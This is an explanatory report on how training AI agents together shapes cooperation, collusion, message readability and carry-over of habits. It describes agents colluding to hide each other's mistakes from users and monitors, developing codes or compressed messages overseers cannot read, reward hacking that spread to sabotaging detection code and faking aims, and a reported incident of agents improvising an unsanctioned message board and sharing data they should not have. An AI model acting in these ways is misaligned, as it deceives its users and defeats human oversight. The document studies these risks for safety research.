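Hughes and colleagues tested the idea on groups of five agents in two longer games. Agents in these games earn points at different times, so they compared running totals that gave recent points more weight. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Groups of guilty agents did well, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help, because envious agents can fine those who stay in the orchard, but agents don't learn to clean from being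 fined.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Envy worked better than guilt in this game, and one envious agent among five was enough to make the apples last. It fined agents that took too much, losing 1 point for each fine while the target lost 50. The group lost an enormous number of points to these fines.

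The envy and guilt signals both seem to have worked as early warnings. The harm from overpicking comes much later, so a learner has trouble connecting it to the overpicking, but the signals arrive immediately. When the researchers delayed the signals, the benefit disappeared.

The remedy assumes that every agent can see the others' rewards. This is easy in a simulation, but companies won't usually publish their agents' rewards, and people have no numerical reward to observe. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

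### Learning that takes the other learner into account

Opponent shaping changes how an agent learns without changing the rewards. An ordinary learner updates its policy in the way that would most increase its reward if the other agent stayed the same. A shaping agent also accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

The best-known method is Foerster and colleagues' LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards they can expect. An independent learner moves θ₁ in the direction ∂V₁/∂θ₁, which raises its own reward fastest. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own,

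Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the size of the step. It then tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the reward it would get after that step. Since Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, the agent can work out how changing its own policy would redirect the other's learning. Its update follows

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary one. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 would gain if agent 2 changed, and the last factor measures how much agent 1 can increase agent 2's incentive to make that change.

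As a simplified example, let θ₂ be agent 2's tendency to cooperate and θ₁ be agent 1's tendency to return cooperation. Returning cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff now, so suppose ∂V₁/∂θ₁ = −0.5. Suppose also that agent 1 gains 4 for each unit increase in θ₂, the last factor is 1, and η = 0.25. The total is −0.5 + 0.25 · 4 · 1 = 0.5. An independent learner would become less willing to return cooperation, but the LOLA agent becomes more willing.

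Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Their play matched tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, in 81% of cases, compared with 20.8% for independent learners.

The method makes two strong assumptions. The first is that each agent knows the other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested agents that had to estimate them from behaviour, in a coin-collecting game where agents cooperate by leaving coins of their partner's colour alone. The share of coins that agents took in their own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%. The second assumption is that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes this as a kind of arrogance, because each agent expects to shape its partner without being shaped in return.

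LOLA also takes far too much computing for a language model. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper relative called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is the amount by which an action turned out better than the agent's average. An ordinary learner reinforces an action at time t in proportion to its own advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + c · A₂(t) · H₁(t),

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, H₁(t) adds up agent 1's own earlier advantages with more weight on recent ones, and c is a constant. Suppose that asking for fewer coins costs agent 1 a point and gains its partner 4, and that c = 0.5. If things have been going well for agent 1, with H₁ = 2, the total is −1 + 4 = 3, and training reinforces the generous offer. If things have been going badly, with H₁ = −2, the total is −5, and training discourages it. The formula builds reciprocity into the learning rule.

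In Trust-and-Split, the resulting agents averaged 41.6 with one another. Against greedy agents they scored 26.2, slightly less than their opponents' 30.0. A new model trained against one of them for its own reward learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned more reward. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and when the researchers used the same settings on Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The method also requires access to the partner's advantages during training, which rival companies would have little reason to share.

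### Cooperation that begins as extortion

An agent can also shape another learner in order to exploit it. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can extort a partner that adapts. Suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extorter defected, and 0 after both defected. A partner that always defects soon earns 1 a round. A partner that always cooperates earns 1.91, the most it can get against this strategy, while the extorter earns 3.73. A learner that follows its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate every round with a partner that cooperates in only 7 rounds out of 11.

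*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that extortion can lead to cooperation. Each learning-aware agent had a long record of many games with the same partner, so it could see how the partner changed while learning. It didn't need to know the partner's parameters or learning algorithm. When these agents trained with ordinary learners, they learned to extort them. When two extorters then trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

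Groups that contained only learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection. Cooperation appeared in mixed groups, where the short-sighted learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to stop constantly defecting. The researchers also use this result to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent that looks a few learning steps ahead is in effect playing against both an ordinary learner and another learning-aware agent. If it looks many steps ahead, it treats its opponent only as a learner to exploit. Two such agents then try to extort each other, and both do badly.

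Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result with a much simpler method. They used sequence models, the broad type of network behind language models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their parameters. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from their partner's moves.

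These agents learned to cooperate with one another. But they ended up defecting when the researchers told each agent who its partner was, and also when the researchers instead removed the fixed strategies.

Further experiments showed why. An agent that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and switch to the best reply within a single game. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because a player that adapts to others can be steered by them. When two of these extorters trained together, they began to cooperate, as in the earlier study.

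This is some of the best evidence against the view that rewards matter more than training partners. The payoffs and the learning method stayed the same throughout, and whether the agents cooperated depended on the mix of partners. The result may also help explain why Piche and colleagues' models, which trained only against themselves, turned greedy. Adding older copies of the same model as opponents didn't fix that, perhaps because the copies were too much alike. But Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, with small networks, and nobody knows whether the result holds for large language models doing real work.

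This way of getting cooperation is also worrying, because the agents cooperate with partners that can push back and may take advantage of the rest. The Advantage Alignment agents, for example, scored 44.9 against 37.1 for partners that always tried to raise the joint score. A patient, accommodating user looks more like one of those partners than like an agent that can push back.

### Rules that agents enforce on one another

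In a larger group, agents can also use norms to regulate one another's behaviour. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble learning which berry had made them ill. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo and other agents punished those who did, because the punishment was immediate.

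In the middle stages of learning, the agents did even better when the researchers added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in a later account of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), that punishing offenders and obeying rules are both skills that agents have to practise. A pointless rule gives them more practice, so they enforce the important rule better.

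The researchers chose those taboos themselves. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rules develop during training. Each agent saw every punishment in the group and trained a classifier to predict what the group would punish. The agent received a bonus for punishing behaviour its classifier marked as forbidden, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

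In one of their games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. With the classifier and its bonus, groups settled on a single colour more often and earned more, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished at least as much as before, but aimed their punishment at agents that planted the wrong colour or didn't plant at all.

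Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. A few agents happened to plant blue early on, others happened to punish those who didn't, and this chance pattern became a rule once the classifiers had learned it. The norms were also fragile, and the group's gains faded unless the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a while. One possible reason is that once everybody obeys a rule, the classifier gets no new examples of offences and loses its ability to recognise them.

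This approach needs less information than envy and guilt do, because agents have to see only punishments and not rewards. But it assumes that the punishments are public, and the benefit was smaller when agents learned only from the ones they saw themselves. The researchers also wrote the wish to punish along with the group into the reward, so it didn't develop by itself. A group that can settle on blue berries could also settle on a rule that its users dislike, which matters for anyone who wants to use norm enforcement as a safety method.

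### Cooking with people

All these agents learned to cooperate with other programs. Much of the research on whether such skills work with people uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it out and serve it. According to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), all players get the same reward for each soup, and if both try to step onto the same square, neither moves.

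In Overcooked, all players receive the same payoff, so nobody gains by defecting. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) still found that agents trained by self-play worked very well with themselves and much worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with a human imitator did significantly better with that program. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

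Agents trained with copies of themselves can fail to cooperate with people because they learn arbitrary conventions. Suppose two cooks have to pass each other in a corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Two copies of one network soon settle on a side and stop colliding. A person who keeps to the other side will block the agent every time, even though both have the same goal. Self-play doesn't teach an agent to handle this, because its partner always shares its habits. The gains that Carroll and colleagues saw came from agents that adapted to what the person was doing.

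One answer is to vary the partners an agent trains with. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind ran self-play several times from different random starts and saved copies of the agents from early, middle and late in each run. They trained a new agent to work with all the copies, which differed in habits and skill. This method, called fictitious co-play, used no data from people. The new agent still scored higher with human partners than agents trained by ordinary self-play, and people preferred it.

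Partners who all want the highest score are still rather alike. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play kept adding onions, which turned the person's tomato soup into a worthless mixture. The paper's remedy is to add training partners with odd preferences, even ones that lower the score. This kind of variety matters more for alignment, because a user's aims may differ from anything the designers chose to reward.

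*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes training an agent with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in one kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Of 5,000 observations that the agent encountered while playing with people, 2,349 matched one specific convention with a probability above 50%. Slightly more than half had no such clear match, so the agent may have coped because it had seen a wide range of situations.

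In 2025, Kunal Jha, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained agents in a cooking game with a single partner but across an enormous number of computer-generated kitchens. These agents worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. A routine that depends on the position of one counter is useless in a different kitchen, so this training should favour habits that work almost anywhere. If the finding holds up outside such games, developers could get much of the benefit of training with human partners without having to imitate the full variety of people.

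These studies measure whether an agent can work with people who share its goal. They provide little evidence about whether it would treat people fairly when their interests differ from its own, which is the situation where the extorting agents are most concerning.

### When cooperation is collusion

The payoff table of a social dilemma includes only the players. Suppose two shops that use AI agents to set prices are in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The shops earn 3 each if both keep prices high and 1 each if both undercut, but undercutting saves their customers a total of 6. Cooperation therefore raises the agents' total from 2 to 6 but lowers the total for everyone, including customers, from 8 to 6.

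The agents behave here as they do in the good cases, trusting each other and punishing cheats. By the same calculation, permanent retaliation sustains the cartel if d is at least 0.5. A method that helps agents escape mutual defection will also help them fix prices. Whether their cooperation is collusion depends on who it leaves worse off and whether that person would have agreed to it.

The person who bears it can be the agents' own user. Say a user has two agents check each other's code, and wants each to report the other's mistakes. For the agents, the cooperative choice may be to let mistakes pass. Use the same payoffs, with 3 each if both stay silent, 1 each if both report, and T for an agent that reports a silent partner, which gets 0. Silence backed by permanent retaliation holds if

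d ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1).

At T = 5 this gives a minimum discount factor of 0.5, as before. Raising T, the reward for reporting, makes silence harder to sustain, but slowly. At T = 9 the agents need a discount factor of 0.75, and at the 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, T would have to exceed 51 to make silence unsustainable. Large rewards also create a new problem, because once T is above 6, two patient agents can do better than silence by taking turns planting mistakes for each other to report.

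It may be easier to keep the agents from meeting again, or from recognising each other if they do, because they then can't retaliate against an agent that didn't cooperate. But agents that share a habit of cooperating, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in the Hugging Face break-in, may cooperate without the threat of retaliation.

Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, and ideally from a different model family, though using a different family is less common in practice. He is mainly worried that copies of a model will go wrong in the same way at the same time. The advice also makes sense as a guard against collusion, because a different model is less likely to share the agents' conventions. It would help less if developers succeeded in training models to cooperate with any partner, since a monitor would then also cooperate with the agents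 it is supposed to report.

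## Whether agents' messages stay readable to people

A monitor can catch agents that hide each other's misbehavior only if it can understand their messages. The case for training agents together is therefore stronger if their messages stay readable than if they develop private codes. If readability depends mostly on the reward, developers may be able to preserve it while still training agents in groups.

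### Why any code will do

The usual model of how signals get their meaning is the signalling game, from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act fits the state. Lewis started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, 2020).

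Suppose the two routes are equally likely, and both players earn 1 if the receiver guards the right one and 0 otherwise. They earn 1 every time with either Revere's code or its reverse, which uses two lanterns for land and one for sea. If the receiver ignores the lanterns, they average 0.5. The rewards therefore give the players a reason to use a code, but no reason to prefer one of these codes over the other.

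Simple learners settle the matter by luck. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the learning with urns. The sender has an urn for each route, with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with one ball for each act. Both draw balls at random to decide what to do, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind it drew. Say the British come by land, the sender happens to hang one lantern and the receiver happens to guard the road. The next time they come by land, the sender hangs one lantern with probability 2/3, and a receiver who sees one lantern guards the road with probability 2/3. The chance of success has risen from 1/2 to

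2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 11/18,

where the second term covers the case of two lanterns. Each success makes the same choices more likely. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) reports a proof by Argiento and colleagues that such learners eventually reach a one-to-one code in this game. By symmetry, either code is equally likely.

If agents have n states to describe and n signals to describe them with, there are n! equally good codes, or 3,628,800 for ten states. Agents that start without a language have no reason to find the code that matches English. An outsider could still learn a ten-word code by watching what the agents do. Larger codes are much harder to learn this way unless they are compositional, meaning that the meaning of a message follows from its parts and how they are combined. For example, someone who knows the words for "red" and "square" can understand "red square"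 the first time.

### Codes that work but have no words

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents would invent a compositional language. Their game had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent saw an object, and the other had to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Only the second agent knew which two. The agents took turns sending one symbol at a time for two rounds, and shared a reward if the answer was correct.

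The agents learned the game almost perfectly in every version. When each had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two turns to name the whole object. The pair "14, 31", for example, stood for a red, filled triangle. This code had no word for red, so it was little use for objects the agents hadn't trained on, and they named both attributes correctly only 25.6% of the time.

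The researchers then allowed 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way. The same symbol meant different things in the first and second rounds, and accuracy on new objects was 38.5%. Symbols kept their meaning only when the researchers cut the answer symbols to 4 and erased the answering agent's memory after each round. Accuracy on new objects then rose to 74.4%, and a person could read the whole code from a small table.

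Few developers would erase an assistant's memory to make its messages easier to read. But the experiment also shows that a compositional code helps the agents themselves when they meet something new. Training that kept supplying new combinations might therefore reward a compositional code without such severe limits, although Kottur and colleagues didn't try this.

Another common feature of human language is that frequent words tend to be short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker network and a listener network on 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 13% of the time. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long in the main tests. The networks that learned the task used their longest messages for the most common inputs, because long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart and the speaker wasn't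 penalized for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, common inputs got shorter messages. People shorten common words because speaking takes effort, but networks face no such pressure unless their designers build it into the reward.

### Whether a message changes anything

Agents may also fail to develop any code if their interests conflict. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, to which each agent assigned different, private values. The agents could make binding proposals or send non-binding strings of symbols, which economists call cheap talk.

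Agents rewarded only for their own score did not benefit from cheap talk, meaning messages that don't commit the sender to anything. They reached 75% of the best possible joint score when cheap talk was their only channel, compared with 77% when they couldn't communicate. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Agents rewarded for the pair's total score reached 99% with cheap talk and 95% without communication. One of the two did the talking, and a classifier that read the messages could identify that agent's private values 81% of the time, compared with 20% without the messages.

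Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to talk if they met repeatedly, because they could then punish lies. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes a similar failure of cheap talk among selfish agents in sequential social dilemmas. But language models already share a language before they meet. In Trust-and-Split, selfish models honestly told each other their hands and then demanded every coin. Conflict among language models is therefore more likely to make their messages false than meaningless.

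Even a message that seems meaningful may have no effect on the receiver. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where it changes what the receiver does. In the paper's experiments, agents exchanged messages and then chose actions in small games whose payoffs changed every round. The messages helped to predict the sender's next action, so they looked like announcements of its plans.

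The researchers then trained agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random one before delivery. An agent's messages still predicted its actions about as well as before, although no other agent received them. The link arose because the same layers of the network produced both the message and the action. It nearly disappeared when the researchers used a separate network for each.

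Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and seeing whether the receiver acts differently. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, is

CIC = Σ p(a, m) · log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))],

where the sum runs over messages m and the receiver's actions a, and the probabilities come from setting the message by hand in the same situation. With two equally common messages and two actions, a receiver that ignores them scores 0 and one that always obeys them scores 1. A receiver that obeys 90% of the time scores about 0.53. In the experiment, changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

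The same test would be useful for teams of language models. A log of sensible English can mislead a supervisor if the agents' decisions don't depend on it. An auditor could replace one message, rerun the next step and see whether the result changes.

### When agents start with human language

Language models don't have to invent a code, but a task reward doesn't make them keep the one they have. Researchers call a gradual departure from human language during training language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured it with a translation game. Agent A translated a French picture caption into English, and agent B translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. Agent A's reward was

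R = log p_B(German | English message),

which is higher the more likely agent B finds the correct German sentence after reading the message. Agent B learned too, and neither earned anything for good English. The table gives scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover the different language models that the researchers used to judge the English.

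| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the human translations | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only agent B learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for likely English | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
| Both learn, with rewards for likely English and for matching the picture | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved by about 8 points while the English fell by 15. But letting agent B learn was enough to gain about 6 of those 8 points without any drift. Adding β · log p_LM(message) to the reward, where p_LM is a language model's estimate of how likely the message is as English, improved both languages.

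This extra reward measures only whether a message sounds like English. Lee and colleagues point out that two agents could agree that "democracy is a political system" means two elephants and a lion. The researchers therefore also rewarded messages that matched the picture, which recovered a little more of the lost English.

For today's language models, the usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model, which *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists among the defences against drift. Training then maximises

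E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

where x is what the model has read, y is what it writes and r is the task reward. π is the model in training, π₀ is the original and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

If the rewards stay fixed, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of one message against another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. Suppose a model originally uses a shorthand once in 1,000 messages, and the shorthand gets 0.5 more reward than ordinary wording. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the odds rise 148-fold and the model uses the shorthand about 13% of the time. With a strong one (β = 1), that share stays below 0.2%. A weak penalty therefore limits drift without preventing it,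 and a strong penalty also prevents useful changes.

Because π₀ takes context into account, a sudden remark about democracy would incur a large penalty. The penalty is less effective at preventing words from changing meaning, because it measures what a model writes, not how its partner interprets it. Meanings can also shift within a single model. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning.

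### Drift without company

Other agents are not necessarily the cause of unreadable text in a socially trained model. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school mathematics problems without other agents. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions, while others were rewarded only for the right final answer. They then showed parts of each copy's reasoning to other models, without the question, and tested how well those models could guess the copy's answer.

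Llama and Gemma copies trained with reward produced reasoning that was harder to follow. For Qwen there was almost no difference, probably because it could already solve most of the problems it solved after training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning drifts as a side effect of discovering new methods. Llama and Gemma copies trained with reward in separate runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. A monitor built from the same original model might therefore have trouble following the reasoning of the model it watches.

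Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that a model has to become unreadable to do well, because they define drift as the KL divergence between human text and the model's text, including its answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. Counting only the answers, a model that gives the wrong one 1% of the time has a drift of 0.43, and a model that gives it 0.01% of the time has a drift of 1.34. Both could write perfect English. They acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, though they still count it as drift in language.

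Training models to write readably lowered performance in one experiment and raised it in another. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that its R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the text easier to read but lowered performance. In Lee and colleagues' game, rewarding good English raised performance. The results probably differ because only R1-Zero read its own reasoning, whereas agent B had learned its English from human translations and understood ordinary English best. If so, a partner that already knows human language can help keep messages readable, as long as it doesn't adapt too much to what it receives.

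### Short messages under token limits

Pressure to save tokens makes messages shorter, as it did for Hugging Face's number-sorting team, but not always harder to read. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents learned to bid for the right to speak. When their token budget was tight, full-text messages fell to 2.1% of their choices on science and technology questions, and keywords rose to 48.9%. People can usually read keywords, but keywords leave out the reasons a supervisor would want to check.

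Models can compress their messages much further when asked. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) reports that agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro could still coordinate while using 39% fewer tokens, in messages that people found less readable. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models can develop more efficient variants of language when prompted. Neither result came from training, so they show that models can write this way, not that they tend to. But a reward for brevity could reinforce such messages if a model happened to try them.

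Some agents are trained to communicate without words. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes training models to send one another compressed internal states, which people can't read without special tools. Other experiments have shown that some training pressures can produce hidden messages.

Developers can instead reward readability. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Optima, which trains agents for task performance, brevity and readable messages at the same time. Training an agent with partners that don't learn may also help. Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to direct models such as GPT-5 and Claude with instructions in natural language. Sakana AI couldn't retrain those models to understand a private code. Using partners that don't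 learn is only a partial safeguard, because the Gemini experiment suggests that existing models already understand some text that people find hard to follow.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposes testing agents on shared events, letting them rely only on terms they apply in the same way, and repeating the tests to catch changes in usage. The method cut disagreements between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But agents can agree with one another and still use a word differently from people, so people would have to take part in the tests too. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) suggests letting large models reason in compact symbols while smaller ones write a readable explanation at the end. A supervisor could read that explanation, but it may leave out what decided the result.

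The most encouraging evidence for social training comes from models trained to communicate with people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes training models in simulated games where they had to identify pictures, favouring short messages that succeeded. Over repeated games with people, the models communicated more and more efficiently. In the conference talk *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills*, Stengel-Eskin described using similar games between models to teach them to state how confident they are and report their reasoning faithfully. Messages can evidently be both short and clear to a person who has followed the conversation from the start, but an auditor who opens the log halfway through may not understand them.

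None of these experiments includes a matched frontier model trained alone, so the effect of training among other agents on readability remains unmeasured at that scale. Readable messages protect people only if someone reads them. Anderson points out that OpenAI cleared its agents' first message board without detecting it.

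## Whether habits learned among agents carry over to other settings

Most of the agents described so far were tested in the same kind of game they trained in. The effect of social training on alignment depends heavily on carry-over, meaning whether a habit appears in settings where nobody trained it. For example, a poker program that bluffs only at poker does no harm, and a model that divides coins fairly but lies to its users is not much help.

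Whether a habit carries over is hard to predict because the same rewards can teach a narrow rule or a broad one. Suppose a model earns reward by exchanging messages with other agents, and always has an official messaging tool. It could learn to work with other agents only when it has the tool, or whenever it can. Both rules earn the same reward, so the only way to tell which one the model has learned is to test it on a task without the tool.

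Developers can add such tasks to the training, but this helps only if they notice the bad behaviour. Suppose that in these tasks a model gains g points by secretly contacting another agent if no monitor notices, and loses k points if one does. If monitors notice with probability p, the broad rule earns more than the narrow one when

(1 − p) · g > p · k, which means p < g / (g + k).

With g = 1 and k = 4, training favours the broad rule whenever monitors catch fewer than one secret contact in five.

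### One bad habit can bring others

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow fault can make it misbehave much more broadly. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

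They also trained a copy on the same insecure code, but had the user explain that it was for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change. The first model probably changed because of what the code implied about whoever would write it.

In a simplified picture, training shifts the odds between characters the model could play. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a helpful programmer over a malicious one, and the malicious programmer is twice as likely to write each insecure answer. Ten such answers multiply the odds of malice by 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code, a helpful programmer is just as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds don't change. This picture explains how one sentence of context could make so much difference, though networks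 don't literally compute these odds.

Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could have a similar effect in realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things it had not been rewarded for, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

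Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made this model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The good behaviour had therefore carried over less widely than the bad. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. This fits the shifting-odds explanation, because cheating with permission is weak evidence about a model's character. However, developers have to know about a bad habit before they can use this method, and the habit itself remains.

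Neither experiment involved training among other agents, but the results suggest that the lies and sabotage social training can reward might spread to other settings. They also suggest that such habits should spread less when the behavior is permitted. Bluffing is part of poker, so learning it should spread less than learning to invent evidence, as the Among Us crewmates did without being asked. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same bluffing game with the same rewards, telling one that bluffing is allowed and the other to be honest. They would then measure how often each copy lies to users about its work.

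### Moral rewards in unfamiliar games

Good habits can also carry over, at least between simple games. In 2025, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian version received the sum of both players' payoffs as its reward (w = 1 in the earlier formula). Another version lost points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Some of the moral strategies carried over when the researchers gave the models other two-player games with different payoffs.

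They also found that moral rewards could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. This is mild evidence against Ngo's worry that late training can't remove motives learned in an earlier stage. However, the selfish stage was short, and the model had little reason or ability to hide its motives.

A model that cooperates in a new game may have learned a principle, or it may have learned to pick whichever move sounds friendlier. Researchers can test which it learned with a game where the two lead to different choices. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both give way, they get 3 points each. If only one gives way, it gets 1 point and the other gets 6. If neither does, both get nothing. Against a driver that always gives way, a model that cares about the total should drive on, because that makes the total 7 instead of 6. A model that has only learned to pick the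 friendlier-sounding move will give way.

All these games also have two clearly labelled moves and a table of points, which a user's request to fix some code does not. The harmful habits in the other two experiments spread much further, from programming to questions about humanity's future. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers tested, since Tennant and her co-authors tested for cooperation in games and not for honesty with users.

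### Isolated agents that found one another

The best-known case of possible carry-over from social training is the behaviour behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents' unsanctioned messages had begun two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI, an agent working on a task by itself needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for it in a software store that many agents used. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store worked as a message board. In July, agents built a new board during a cybersecurity test, and some of them were copies of a model that had been in training while the first board existed.

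OpenAI believes that the habit came from training with its official collaboration tool, because working with others is useful there. The company reviewed its models' recorded reasoning and found rare cases in which agents had improvised a communication channel while the tool was switched off. Typically, one agent wrote a note for itself, perhaps as a memory aid, and another found it and inferred that it was not alone. Training then reinforced the behaviour.

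If this account is right, the biggest step came during training, when the model went from using an official tool to improvising a channel without one. The step from training to the July test was much smaller, because the model had already practised with the same software store in training. The agents did not need a general desire for company to repeat something that had worked before.

OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication during one of the model's training runs. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Reward may have strengthened the more useful kinds of contact, or the model may have become more capable and so done more with each contact. The data fit either explanation. A developer who tracked only the total number of incidents could have missed the rise in serious cases.

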